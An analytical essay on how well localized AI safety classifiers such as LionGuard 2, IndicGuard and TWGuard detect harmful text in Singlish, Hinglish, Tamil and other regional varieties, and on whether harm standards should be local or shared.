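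LoRA doesn't always require expensive hardware. For *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) adapted Google's Gemma 3 4B on two T4 GPUs, each with less than 15 gigabytes of memory. They compressed the frozen weights to four bits each and trained for one pass through the data. The guardrail reads a conversation and a list of 23 categories, then writes whether the prompt and the answer are safe and which categories apply. A program has to extract the verdict from this text, which can fail if the format is wrong. Such failures seem rare, since Kabir and colleagues found only five unreadable outputs when they tested IndicGuard.

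IndicGuard averaged an F1 of 0.880 on prompts and 0.885 on answers across ten Indian languages and English. But Bramhecha and colleagues produced most of the data with Google Translate, so the test texts resemble the training texts more closely than real messages would. Training on translations in each language's own script may also explain why IndicGuard's miss rate doubled on romanized Bangla.

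They also report that IndicGuard rejected none of the safe prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous and truly unsafe ones for comparison. It rejected 58.57% of the unsafe prompts. These figures don't fit XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The published percentages, including an overall accuracy of 58.67%, match a test of 450 prompts in which only one counted as safe:

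263 rejected ÷ 449 "unsafe" prompts = 58.57%

(263 + 1) correct ÷ 450 prompts = 58.67%

The evaluation apparently counted 249 safe prompts as unsafe. If so, at least 63 of the 263 rejected prompts were safe, because XSTest has only 200 unsafe ones. IndicGuard's false alarm rate on XSTest would then be at least 25%, not zero. That would fit Kabir and colleagues' results, in which IndicGuard had the most false alarms of the three guardrails on text in Bangla script.

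### LionGuard in the Singapore government

LionGuard 2 has replaced LionGuard 1 on AI Guardian, GovTech's platform for testing and protecting government AI applications. GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025) describes the platform's two main tools, Litmus, which agencies use to test an application before launch, and Sentinel, which they use to apply guardrails once people are using it. A developer can add LionGuard to an ordinary chatbot request, and it can check both the prompt and the answer.

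Sentinel runs LionGuard alongside other guardrails because a harm classifier doesn't cover every risk. In a sample output that GovTech published, LionGuard 1 scores a text 0 in every category, while a separate guardrail scores it 0.98 as an attempt to make the chatbot ignore its rules.

GovTech's *Sentinel* (2025), a page last updated in May 2025, labels the service a proof of concept. Undated GovTech documentation describes a closed beta for public officers. By November 2025, GovTech was advising agencies to apply Sentinel's guardrails before deploying an application.

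Only government applications can use the managed service, but LionGuard 2's weights are public for research and public-interest use. An outside developer who runs the model also needs an OpenAI account to obtain the embeddings.

Tan and colleagues describe the deployment as validation of their approach, and it does show that a government agency found the design practical to run. But they don't report how many messages LionGuard 2 checks, how many it blocks or how often officers find it was wrong. They plan to monitor its performance through AI Guardian and retrain it as needs change, and they recommend human oversight where the stakes are high.

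## Whether a local classifier works outside its own data

Developers usually test a classifier on texts held back from its training data. Those texts come from the same sources and have the same kind of labels, so a good score may not carry over to other data. For the first LionGuard, Foo and Khoo kept whole forum threads together so that replies to the same post could not end up in both the training and test data. They still warned that the classifier might not generalize to other domains and languages.

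### New texts in the same variety

On Foo and Khoo's own test data, LionGuard 1 had a PR-AUC of 0.819, against 0.675 for OpenAI's moderation service. Tan and colleagues found that an updated LionGuard 1 did worse than OpenAI's service on the Singlish part of RabakBench, with an F1 of 58.4 against 64.0. The switch from PR-AUC to F1 doesn't explain the reversal, because LionGuard 1 also had the higher F1 on its own data.

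The red-teaming behind part of RabakBench can't easily explain it either. Its five targets included both LionGuard 1 and OpenAI's service, and it produced only 293 of the 1,341 texts, according to Chua and colleagues. LionGuard 1 also lost its lead on the test set that Tan and colleagues built for LionGuard 2, scoring 53.7 against 54.7 for OpenAI's service. That test set draws on the same forums and contains no red-teaming.

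That test set differs from Foo and Khoo's in two other ways. More than half of its texts are chatbot queries instead of comments, and its labels follow a newer taxonomy with a broad category for misconduct. LionGuard 1's training data consisted only of comments and included just 147 examples of encouraging public harm. Its early lead therefore seems to have depended partly on a test whose texts and label definitions resembled those in its training data.

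Scores for Hinglish classifiers fell much more when they were tested on a different dataset. Chebolu and colleagues trained four language models on each of two Hinglish collections, BullyExplain (6,394 posts) and Hinglish Headlines (18,148 posts), and tested them on both. They did the same with ToxGate, their system for combining a language model with three toxicity tools. The table gives F1 averaged over the abusive and harmless classes and over the four models.

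| Training data | Test data | Language model alone | With ToxGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BullyExplain | BullyExplain | 0.823 | 0.827 |
| Headlines | Headlines | 0.944 | 0.950 |
| BullyExplain | Headlines | 0.623 | 0.738 |
| Headlines | BullyExplain | 0.508 | 0.526 |

Chebolu and colleagues report that the plain models averaged 0.909 on their own datasets and 0.565 on other data. Only the first average includes a third collection, on which every model scored about 0.96. For the two Hinglish collections alone, the average fell from 0.883 to 0.565.

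Flipping a coin for each post would score about 0.50, so the plain models trained on Headlines were almost useless on BullyExplain, even though Headlines is nearly three times as large. Both collections are in Hinglish, so the language can't be the main obstacle. The models had probably learned the topics in Headlines, or its annotators' idea of abuse, which may differ from the idea of bullying used to label BullyExplain. The experiment can't separate these explanations because nobody relabelled both collections under the same rules.

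With ToxGate, the average after the move rose from 0.565 to 0.632. More than half of that gain comes from one of the eight combinations, in which MuRIL, the encoder for Indian languages, went from 0.527 to 0.813. The other seven gained about 0.035 on average. Without the tool for Indian languages, the overall average was only 0.589. But Chebolu and colleagues can't rule out that its developers trained it on some of the same public posts. If they did, part of the gain comes from overlap between the tool's training data and the test data.

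### From Singlish to standard English

Tan and colleagues tested both LionGuards on three public English datasets. BeaverTails contains questions to chatbots and the chatbots' answers, with human safety labels. SORRY-Bench contains only unsafe requests and is meant mainly to test whether chatbots refuse them. The third is a moderation test set that OpenAI published. The table gives F1 scores.

| Classifier | BeaverTails | SORRY-Bench | OpenAI's test set |
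|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 1 | 35.0 | 31.6 | 55.8 |
| LionGuard 2 | 73.7 | 73.7 | 70.5 |
| OpenAI moderation | 65.4 | 45.3 | 77.1 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 76.4 | 50.7 | 77.4 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 54.6 | 44.7 | 70.6 |
| Google Model Armor | 51.3 | 42.7 | 74.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 68.2 | 62.5 | 82.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 67.0 | 58.7 | 77.5 |

LionGuard 1 came last on all three. Its training data lacked standard English, but it also lacked chatbot conversations and requests, which make up BeaverTails and SORRY-Bench, and this second gap may have mattered more.

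LionGuard 2 did far better. It uses a different embedding model, and its training texts include chatbot queries (about 8%) and texts from public English datasets (14%). It ranked second on BeaverTails and first on SORRY-Bench, but second to last on OpenAI's test set.

The SORRY-Bench result is less impressive than it looks. Every request in the test is unsafe, so a classifier can't raise a false alarm and its precision is always 1. The recall then follows from the F1:

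recall = F1 ÷ (2 − F1)

LionGuard 2 caught about 58% of the requests, Llama Guard 3 about 45% and LionGuard 1 about 19%. All the requests were harmful, so these figures don't show how often each classifier wrongly flags safe text. OpenAI's test set also contains safe texts, and flagging them lowers a classifier's score.

An outside test suggests that LionGuard 2 does flag too much in English. In *SEA-Guard*'s comparison of guardrails on the general part of SEA-SafeguardBench, LionGuard 2 flagged 46% of the safe English prompts, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard flagged 21%. Their F1 scores (81.1 and 87.5) imply that they caught about the same share of harmful prompts, 91% and 89%.

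Raising LionGuard 2's threshold would reduce the false alarms but wouldn't close the gap. Its PR-AUC, which measures performance across all thresholds, was 85.6, compared with 94.8 for Qwen3Guard and 88.0 for OpenAI. On chatbot answers in English, it scored 73.9 to Qwen3Guard's 92.0, a wider gap. The team that ran this test was promoting its own rival guardrail but had no obvious reason to favour Qwen3Guard over LionGuard 2.

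Tan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that local data mattered most, since training on the Singaporean texts alone gave an average F1 of 80.3, while training on the public English texts alone gave 45.3. The gap is large enough that local data must have helped a great deal, but the comparison may be uneven. The final training set has 22,431 Singaporean texts and only 3,776 from the English datasets. The English texts also cover a narrower range, consisting of general safety prompts, posts from suicide and depression forums, and titles of pornographic videos. If the English-only version was trained on just these, it had little chance to learn to recognize insults in any variety.

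The averages are also little evidence of how well a classifier handles English. Tan and colleagues don't specify which tests they averaged, and about three quarters of the benchmarks in their paper are Singaporean. A classifier could average 80.3 on such a mixture while doing badly on ordinary English requests.

### Starting from a general model

A developer can also fine-tune a general guardrail on local data, so that the local version builds on its existing ability to detect harm in English. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) did this in *TWGuard* for Taiwan, where people mix Mandarin with Taiwanese Hokkien and sometimes write Hokkien words in Chinese characters chosen for their sound. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 with LoRA on 16,267 prompts, and its F1 on 665 held-out prompts rose from 0.676 to 0.965.

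TWGuard was tested on ToxicChat, an English test set of real chatbot prompts, to check whether local training had damaged its general ability. It scored an F1 of 0.645, against 0.538 for the original Llama Guard 3, so local training seems to have done no harm there and may have helped.

The improvement may not extend to other English tests. Chu and colleagues modelled their annotation on ToxicChat's, so TWGuard may have learned ToxicChat's criteria for what to block. They also took the F1 figure for Llama Guard 3 from the Qwen team's report instead of running the model themselves, and small differences in set-up can change F1. TWGuard still scored lower than the largest Qwen3Guard did in either of its modes.

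TWGuard's score of 0.965 on its own data is a poor guide to how well it would work elsewhere in Taiwan. Chu and colleagues took the safe examples from texts that Perspective and OpenAI's service had given low toxicity scores. This left out many of the harmless texts most likely to cause false alarms, so it isn't surprising that TWGuard had only one false alarm among 532 safe prompts. An LLM wrote almost half of the unsafe examples by turning safe prompts into harmful ones, and these rewritten prompts may have a recognizable style.

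The SEA-Guard models are a second case. They are general models trained further on synthetic prompts and answers about Southeast Asian culture, without any general safety data. On the general English prompts, the largest version had a PR-AUC of 95.9, slightly above Qwen3Guard's 94.8, but it flagged 30% of the safe prompts, compared with Qwen3Guard's 21%. In preliminary experiments, adding general safety data made the model worse on cultural prompts, which suggests that making a local classifier more general can weaken it on local content.

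Both results come from the developers themselves. Still, it makes sense that fine-tuned models would keep more general ability than LionGuard 1. LionGuard 1's linear models can only weigh what the embedding already represents, and their weights were learned entirely from Singaporean forum comments.

### Languages the classifier never learned

LionGuard 2's training data contains no texts wholly in Chinese, Malay or Tamil. Tan and colleagues relied on OpenAI's embedding model to carry over to these languages what the network had learned from Singlish and English. The tests in *SEA-Guard* show how well this works on the general part of the benchmark SEA-SafeguardBench. Tasawong and colleagues report that native speakers approved all 13,830 prompts in the benchmark. The shares of harmful prompts in the table are calculated from the published F1 scores and false alarm rates.

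| Language | LionGuard 2: harmful flagged | LionGuard 2: safe flagged | Qwen3Guard: harmful flagged | Qwen3Guard: safe flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91% | 46% | 89% | 21% |
| Indonesian | 87% | 55% | 88% | 28% |
| Tagalog | 84% | 49% | 84% | 29% |
| Malay | 83% | 45% | 87% | 29% |
| Vietnamese | 74% | 40% | 89% | 25% |
| Thai | 51% | 23% | 86% | 24% |
| Tamil | 43% | 38% | 80% | 24% |
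| Burmese | 15% | 14% | 76% | 22% |

LionGuard 2 did about as well in Tagalog, which GovTech didn't intend it to cover, as in Malay, which it officially supports. The languages it works in evidently depend on the embedding model. In Burmese, the classifier flagged harmful and safe prompts at almost the same rate, so its results were close to random.

Tamil is more worrying, because it is one of Singapore's official languages and GovTech describes LionGuard 2 as partly supporting it. The classifier flagged 43% of the harmful Tamil prompts and 38% of the safe ones. On the Tamil part of RabakBench, Tan and colleagues report an F1 of 66.6 for LionGuard 2, below the 73.4 of Google's Model Armor and even the 69.1 of LionGuard 1. Flagging 63% of those texts at random would also score 69.1, so LionGuard 1's result doesn't show that it can identify harmful Tamil text.

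A smaller test avoids the problem of LLM translation because native speakers wrote its 108 Tamil cases, 72 of them unsafe, for Tan and colleagues. LionGuard 2 classified 41% correctly, while flagging every case would have been 67% accurate. Tan and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and suggest training on better Tamil translations. Until that works, an operator would do better to send Tamil messages to a general guardrail. Chua and colleagues report an F1 of 83.3 for Qwen3Guard on the Tamil part of RabakBench, and the table suggests that it can tell safe Tamil prompts from harmful ones.

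Bramhecha and colleagues tested IndicGuard on prompts in six languages that they had left out of its training.

| Language | F1 on prompts |
|---|---|
| Nepali | 0.839 |
| Assamese | 0.829 |
| Maithili | 0.806 |
| Sanskrit | 0.791 |
| Dogri | 0.769 |
| Konkani | 0.753 |
| Mean of the 11 training languages | 0.880 |

The paper describes the loss as marginal, at roughly 4% to 8%, but its own figures range from 4 points for Nepali to almost 13 for Konkani. That is still good transfer for languages with so little safety data. On answers with cultural content, the hardest category, the Konkani score fell to 0.705.

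However, these languages were not very different from the ones IndicGuard was trained on. Nepali, Maithili, Sanskrit, Dogri and Konkani normally use Devanagari, which was in the training data through Hindi and Marathi, and Assamese shares most of its letters with Bengali. All six are also related to languages in the training data. IndicGuard did worse on romanized Bangla, even though it was trained on Bangla in another script. For this guardrail, training on the script seems to matter more than training on the language.

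The test also kept the same three kinds of content as the training data: general harms, cultural harms and attempts to get around a chatbot's rules. It therefore measures the effect of changing the language while almost everything else stays the same. A complaint written in Nepali on a forum is very different from a translated safety prompt, and the Hinglish results suggest that this difference could hurt the classifier's performance more than the change of language does.

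### LionGuard 2 against the best general guardrails

The strongest evidence for a local classifier is LionGuard 2's F1 of 88.1 on the Singlish part of RabakBench. The best general guardrail that Chua and colleagues tested, gpt-oss-safeguard, scored 81.7. The two scores come from different papers, and the papers' results for the same services, OpenAI's and AWS's, differ by 2 to 3 points. The 6-point gap is larger than that, so it is unlikely to be due to differences in set-up.

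But flagging every text in RabakBench would give an F1 of about 87, so we can't tell from the lead what kind of errors LionGuard 2 makes. Its F1 of 88.1 could mean that it missed 21% of the unsafe texts and had no false alarms, or that it caught every unsafe text but also flagged 88% of the safe ones. Given the high false alarm rates in the other languages, it probably falls between these extremes, with more false alarms than an operator would want.

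The benchmark also favours LionGuard 2. GovTech used the same taxonomy for the classifier and the benchmark, and the same three LLMs labelled the classifier's training data and the test. If these LLMs mislabelled one text in ten, or 134 texts, a classifier that had learned all their mistakes could score 10 percentage points higher in accuracy than one that judged those texts correctly, simply because both would be marked against the wrong labels. The real effect is probably smaller, because LionGuard 2 won't have learned every mistake and other guardrails will share some of them.

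Like LionGuard 2, gpt-oss-safeguard worked from the benchmark's taxonomy, so LionGuard 2's lead over it can't come simply from knowing the definitions. The lead could still come from having the same labellers. The other general guardrails had neither advantage.

Some tests don't use the shared labels. SGHateCheck, the set of short Singaporean sentences for testing hate speech detection, was released in 2024, before any of the three labelling models. On its Singlish sentences, LionGuard 2 scored 98.8, while OpenAI's service, the best of the six general guardrails compared, scored 89.6. This is good evidence that the local classifier has a real advantage, although the test covers only hate speech and one researcher worked on both the test and the classifier.

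The cases that native speakers wrote for GovTech also have human labels. Besides the Tamil ones, they include 117 in Chinese and 166 in Malay, where writers could mix in slang and other languages. LionGuard 2 beat Azure, its closest competitor, by 85.0 to 82.6 in Chinese and by 81.4 to 73.1 in Malay on weighted F1, which averages the scores for the safe and unsafe classes in proportion to their size. The Chinese lead is too small to mean much with 117 cases.

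None of these human-labelled comparisons includes Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard. The claim that locally trained classifiers beat the best general guardrails on Singlish therefore depends on RabakBench, the benchmark that most favours LionGuard 2. There is much stronger evidence that they beat older commercial services such as OpenAI's and Azure's.

LionGuard 2 had no such advantage on another kind of local content. SEA-SafeguardBench includes English requests about things that people in Singapore should not do, of which about 42 are harmful and 173 safe, as inferred from the published scores. LionGuard 2 caught 25 of the harmful requests and Qwen3Guard caught 32, with similar false alarm rates of 38% and 35%. LionGuard 2's PR-AUC was 32.1, against 52.7 for Qwen3Guard and about 20 for guessing. The sample is small, but the result suggests that training on Singaporean forum comments helps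 a classifier recognize local insults but does little to help it recognize requests that Singaporeans would find unacceptable.

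## One safety standard or many

A guardrail may pass a request that most Singaporeans would object to, either because it misinterpreted the request or because it interpreted it correctly but applied a standard under which it is harmless. More local data can correct misinterpretations but not settle disagreements about what a guardrail ought to block.

### Recognizing harm and defining it

Localization can improve a classifier's recognition of harm or change what counts as harm. Teaching a classifier that *ceca* is a slur for Indians only improves recognition, because nearly every policy already bans ethnic abuse. A rough way to tell the difference is to translate a message into standard English, explain the local references and show it to someone who applies a general policy. If that person calls it harmful, the classifier only needed better recognition; otherwise, the standards differ.

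Foo and Khoo adapted LionGuard's categories to two Singaporean codes, the Internet Code of Practice and the Code of Practice for Online Safety. Their list includes "encouraging public harm", which covers vice and organized crime. They found no match for it among OpenAI's or Perspective's categories.

The labelling instructions for RabakBench treat recognition and definition separately. For recognition, Chua and colleagues supply a glossary of about 60 Singlish terms, including *keling*, a slur for Indians, and *chope*, to reserve a seat with one's belongings. For definition, they list eight protected traits: race, religion, descent, place of birth, age, gender, marital and family status, and disability.

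A local definition can reduce protection as well as add to it. Sexual orientation is not on the list, so abuse about it counts as an insult, a category without severity levels. "Kick all Chinese out" is one of the published examples of severe hate speech, but the same demand about gay people would presumably count only as an insult. An operator who sends only severe hate speech to a human moderator would miss the demand about gay people.

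### How annotators judged local taboos

SEA-SafeguardBench goes further than LionGuard in making local custom part of its definition of safety. For the benchmark's requests about things people should not do in a given country, Tasawong and colleagues apply the usual safety categories and also require that a text be appropriate for people who live there "in terms of tradition and regulation".

Annotators could also label a text "sensitive" if it might upset some people without hurting anyone. The guidelines' example is a letter to the King of Thailand that criticizes the Thai government. Tasawong and colleagues also used this label when the annotators had no clear majority. Annotators disagreed about whether criticism of Thailand's royal family was safe. Insulting the royal family has legal consequences in Thailand. Criticizing it is legal, according to the paper, but some people find it inappropriate.

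The table shows how the annotators labelled the 215 requests for each country.

| Country | Safe | Sensitive | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 35% | 48% | 16% |
| Malaysia | 19% | 60% | 21% |
| Myanmar | 28% | 68% | 4% |
| Philippines | 22% | 39% | 40% |
| Singapore | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Thailand | 27% | 37% | 35% |
| Vietnam | 35% | 44% | 20% |

Every request concerned something that people supposedly should not do, yet the annotators called only 22% of the requests harmful. They evidently distinguished breaking a custom from causing harm. The differences between countries are harder to interpret because each country had its own list of topics.

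The 50 annotators were also an unusual group, all students who had passed an English test to enter a top university. Only three spoke Filipino, although the paper describes four annotators for each item. The benchmark uses Tamil for Singapore, so six Tamil speakers probably decided what was appropriate in a country where most people are ethnically Chinese.

Tasawong and colleagues tested guardrails that could only judge text safe or harmful, so they counted "sensitive" requests as safe and "sensitive" answers as harmful. If both the request for the letter to the King and the finished letter were labelled sensitive, a guardrail with a perfect score would accept the request and then block the letter.

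This choice has a large effect on the scores because about 85% of the answers counted as harmful in this part of the benchmark are ones the annotators labelled only "sensitive". Tasawong and colleagues also report results without the sensitive items, but they consider those results less meaningful because handling such cases is the main difficulty in cultural safety.

A third verdict would reflect the annotators' judgement more accurately, but existing guardrails may not be able to provide it. The three models that Tasawong and colleagues examined usually scored sensitive texts as clearly safe or clearly harmful, so an operator couldn't find the disputed cases by looking for intermediate scores.

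### The case for local standards

The argument from legitimacy is that people who live with a rule should have a say in it. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, write the policies of the best-known general guardrails, and these policies aren't culturally neutral. Qwen3Guard, for example, has a category for politically sensitive topics. A country that adopts a general guardrail may be adopting another country's local standard.

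But local authorship alone doesn't make a standard legitimate. Tan and colleagues describe LionGuard 2's taxonomy as customized to the needs of their organization, GovTech, which is a government agency and not a representative sample of Singaporeans. The list of protected traits has some public authority because it draws on the constitution. Its other source, a set of fair employment guidelines, is less suitable because it covers whom an employer may reject, not what a chatbot should treat as hate. The argument from legitimacy supports giving local people a say, but it doesn't show that any existing local taxonomy gives them one.

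The other main argument is that a standard written elsewhere will miss some harms. A general policy may have no category for a request to violate Myanmar's alms-giving traditions, in which case a guardrail enforcing that policy would allow the request even if it interprets the language correctly.

Much of the harm that guardrails miss, however, does not depend on local custom. Ethnic slurs, threats and encouragement of suicide are harmful under almost any policy, and a guardrail that misses them in Singlish needs better data rather than a new definition of harm. Annotators called only a small share of taboo requests harmful, which also suggests that only a modest amount of harm depends on local custom. No one has measured that amount in real traffic, and it could be larger in places with recent religious or ethnic violence, where an apparently mild provocation can have serious consequences.

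### The case for a common standard

To compare a chatbot's safety in Taglish and English, a regulator has to use the same definition of harm for both. Otherwise, a lower score in Taglish could mean that the chatbot is less safe or that the Taglish test is stricter. A shared definition also makes it harder for a company to pick the local test that makes its product look best.

Even with a common written standard, annotators in different countries may interpret the same words differently and so apply different standards in practice. Comparison doesn't require full agreement, because a test can use common definitions for threats, self-harm and ethnic abuse and report local taboos separately.

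Cost is another argument for a common standard. Few small language communities could afford to label a large dataset by hand. If every community also needs its own taxonomy, test set and audits, many will end up with no protection.

The expense argument against separate standards is weaker than it looks because most of the expense comes from detecting harmful language. A developer needs labelled Singlish to detect abuse in Singlish, regardless of who defines abuse. Separate standards mainly duplicate the work of writing policies, comparing them and checking compliance.

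A common standard also doesn't make companies invest. Tamil has over 80 million speakers and an active community of language technologists. Yet *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media* (Bhatia and Elswah, 2025) reports that social media companies had been slow to adopt automated moderation for it, and attributes this partly to low spending and a lack of contact with Tamil experts.

### Dissent and minority speech

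The most serious risk of local standards is that a government or a majority will define its critics' speech as harmful. A rule based on "tradition and regulation" offers little protection against this, because a guardrail that follows the rule correctly will block any political opinion that regulation bans. A guardrail can also block an opinion before anyone else sees it, so the public may never learn how much it suppresses.

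Data collection could create a milder form of the same problem. Foo and Khoo's search terms for potentially harmful threads included "377a" (Singapore's former law against sex between men), "pink dot" (an annual LGBTQ rally) and "presidential election". The terms didn't determine the labels, but if those threads contained more abuse than others, the classifier could have learned to treat the topics as signs of abuse. A team could check for this by measuring how often the classifier flags harmless comments about the same topics.

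Moderation of Tamil content shows that a common standard can silence minorities too. Bhatia and Elswah surveyed 147 frequent social media users in India and Sri Lanka and interviewed 17 people, including moderators and company staff. They found that some companies applied one global policy and used moderators who weren't hired for their knowledge of the language or region. Others adapted some rules and relied more on Tamil speakers, and some Indian companies mixed the two approaches.

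Users complained that platforms left abuse in Tamil online and also removed legitimate posts. Many interviewees said platforms had removed their posts of historical material from Sri Lanka's civil war, particularly if it mentioned the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE). The LTTE was a separatist group, defeated in 2009, that some platforms and governments classify as a terrorist organization. One academic described losing posts of newspaper clippings from the 1980s. Other users blurred images to get them past the filters.

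These accounts don't show how often such removals happen, and some of the critics have a personal stake. Amarasingam and Nandakumar (2021), in *Social Media Platforms are Silencing Social Movements*, accuse platforms of censoring Tamil activists. Nandakumar is an editor at the *Tamil Guardian*, whose Facebook and Instagram accounts were among those taken down, according to Bhatia and Elswah. The complaint is still plausible because classifiers often confuse quoting or documenting something with supporting it.

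Tamil speakers might not have fared any better under a national standard. Bhatia and Elswah recount that Sri Lanka made Sinhalese its only national language in 1956, and that Tamil literature became illegal to import. A "local" standard could be written by the Sri Lankan state, its Tamil minority, the Indian state of Tamil Nadu or Tamil speakers in Canada, and their rules about the LTTE would be very different. An exception for news and history and a working appeal process would have helped the archivists, and either a common or a local standard could include both.

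### Mapping one taxonomy to another

Developers can keep a local taxonomy and translate its labels into a shared one. Tan and colleagues state that each of their labels can be mapped to the frameworks of OpenAI, the large cloud providers and MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Chua and colleagues' mapping for Llama Guard 3 gives a good idea of what is lost in translation, because that model's categories closely follow the MLCommons list.

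| Llama Guard 3 category | RabakBench category |
|---|---|
| Violent crimes | Physical violence and illegal misconduct |
| Defamation | Insults |
| Hate | Hate, both levels |
| Suicide and self-harm | Self-harm, both levels |
| Sexual content | Explicit sexual content only |
| Privacy, elections, intellectual property, specialized advice | None |
| None | Milder sexual content, socially unacceptable behaviour |

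Some of these matches are poor, since most insults are not defamation. Others lose detail. Llama Guard uses a single hate label for both stereotypes and calls for violence, and no later conversion can separate them. Four Llama Guard categories are left out, so a guardrail gets no credit on RabakBench for recognizing false information about how to vote.

Political content is particularly hard to map consistently from one taxonomy to another. When Tan and colleagues converted the labels of public test sets, they classed BeaverTails' category "controversial topics, politics" as socially unacceptable misconduct, but left SORRY-Bench's category for promoting political beliefs out of their taxonomy. These choices affected testing, not LionGuard 2's training data, but they show how converting labels can classify political discussion as harmful without anyone having decided that it should be.

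A more reliable method is to label the same few hundred texts under both taxonomies and publish a table of how often each pair of labels coincides. Readers could see, for example, what share of the texts labelled as insults also count as hate under the shared taxonomy. The table would measure how many distinctions are lost, though it would not recover them.

### A common core with local layers

Another compromise is to share a core set of definitions and let each community add its own. SEA-SafeguardBench does this in the part where native speakers wrote pairs of safe and harmful prompts. That part has 15 categories, including 13 from Llama Guard 3, such as violent crimes and hate, and one for actions that are taboo by law or culture in the writer's country.

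If the local layer can only add prohibitions, though, it does nothing to protect dissent. A safer design would also include a list of protected speech that no local rule could override:

block = core OR (local AND NOT protected)

Suppose the protected list includes peaceful criticism of a government. The letter to the King is then protected, and it violates a local rule but not the core, so the guardrail lets it through. A death threat against the King violates the core, so the guardrail blocks it everywhere. A request for ways to disrupt alms-giving violates only Myanmar's local rule and isn't protected, so the guardrail blocks it only for users in Myanmar.

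The guardrail should also record which rule caused each block. An auditor could then compare blocks under the core rules between countries and look at those under local rules separately. If a new local rule accounted for half of all blocks, the public would have reason to ask why.

This design doesn't remove the political conflict. A government that wants to suppress criticism is unlikely to accept the protected list, and the developer would then have to refuse, withdraw or give in. The classifier must also recognize protected speech, including quotation and satire, in the vernacular. A clear exception for history would not have saved the newspaper clippings if the classifier had mistaken them for propaganda.

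### Classifiers that apply a written policy

Most classifiers learn their definition of harm from labelled examples, so changing the definition requires new labels and more training. Classifiers such as gpt-oss-safeguard instead take a written policy as input with each text, so an operator can change the definition by editing the policy.

The example sentence "Let's talk about how condoms work", from RabakBench's taxonomy, shows how much the policy matters. The table applies two sets of definitions written at GovTech to it.

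| | LionGuard 1 | RabakBench |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as sexual content | Content meant to arouse, or that promotes sexual services | Any reference to sexual acts, body parts or adult themes |
| Sex education | Excluded | Included at the milder level |
| Verdict on the sentence | Safe | Unsafe, level 1 |

The sentence is in standard English, so recognition doesn't explain the difference, and neither does country. The right standard may depend on the application as much as on the place. A sexual health service would need LionGuard 1's definition, while RabakBench's might suit an app for young children better. A single policy-reading classifier could serve both.

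A model can be given a written policy and still apply it badly. On Singlish, gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 68.0 for insults but only 14.3 for socially unacceptable behaviour, which is probably the vaguest of RabakBench's categories and the most dependent on local custom. The model's overall score was much higher, which is possible because a text counts as correctly flagged even if the model chooses the wrong category.

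A short instruction can't replace local knowledge. Tasawong and colleagues told three general LLMs to consider the norms of the relevant country when judging requests about forbidden behaviour. In the regional languages, PR-AUC rose by 7.3 points for a version of Gemma trained on large amounts of Southeast Asian text, but fell by 2.7 points for Llama 3.3 and 1.5 for GPT-4o. The instruction didn't describe the norms, so a detailed policy might have worked better for the other two. The UbuntuGuard results for African languages suggest that the language of the policy may also matter.

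Policy-reading classifiers also make censorship easier. A government that once needed thousands of labelled examples to suppress a topic might now need only one sentence. But a written policy is far easier to inspect than the weights of a trained classifier. Outsiders could test the effect of each rule by removing it and rerunning the same texts, if the operator publishes the policy it actually uses.

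### Official languages and joint tests

Current rules and international tests barely cover mixed vernaculars. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to report indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation. Article 42 requires separate figures for each official language of the member states, but not for other languages or for mixtures. A platform could therefore report good accuracy in both Maltese and English without testing posts that mix them, which are common in Malta.

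National AI safety institutes have jointly tested chatbots in several languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) explains that one aim was to find out whether results change with the language of the test.

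The exercise covered five categories of harm in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*. None of these is a creole or code-mixed variety, and Singlish is missing even though Singapore helped lead the work.

Singapore's media regulator and the organization Humane Intelligence ran a test of LLMs in late 2024. More than 350 people in nine countries looked for stereotypes and bias in four models, in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages Evaluation Report*. People from a region can find stereotypes that a translated test would miss. But if they make up their own prompts, results are harder to compare between countries.

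The institutes could add Singlish, Taglish or Nigerian Pidgin to their joint test without first agreeing on local standards. Native speakers would rewrite the existing prompts as they would normally type them, and the harm categories would stay the same. Any difference from the English results would then mostly reflect how well the models handle each variety, not disagreement about what counts as harm.
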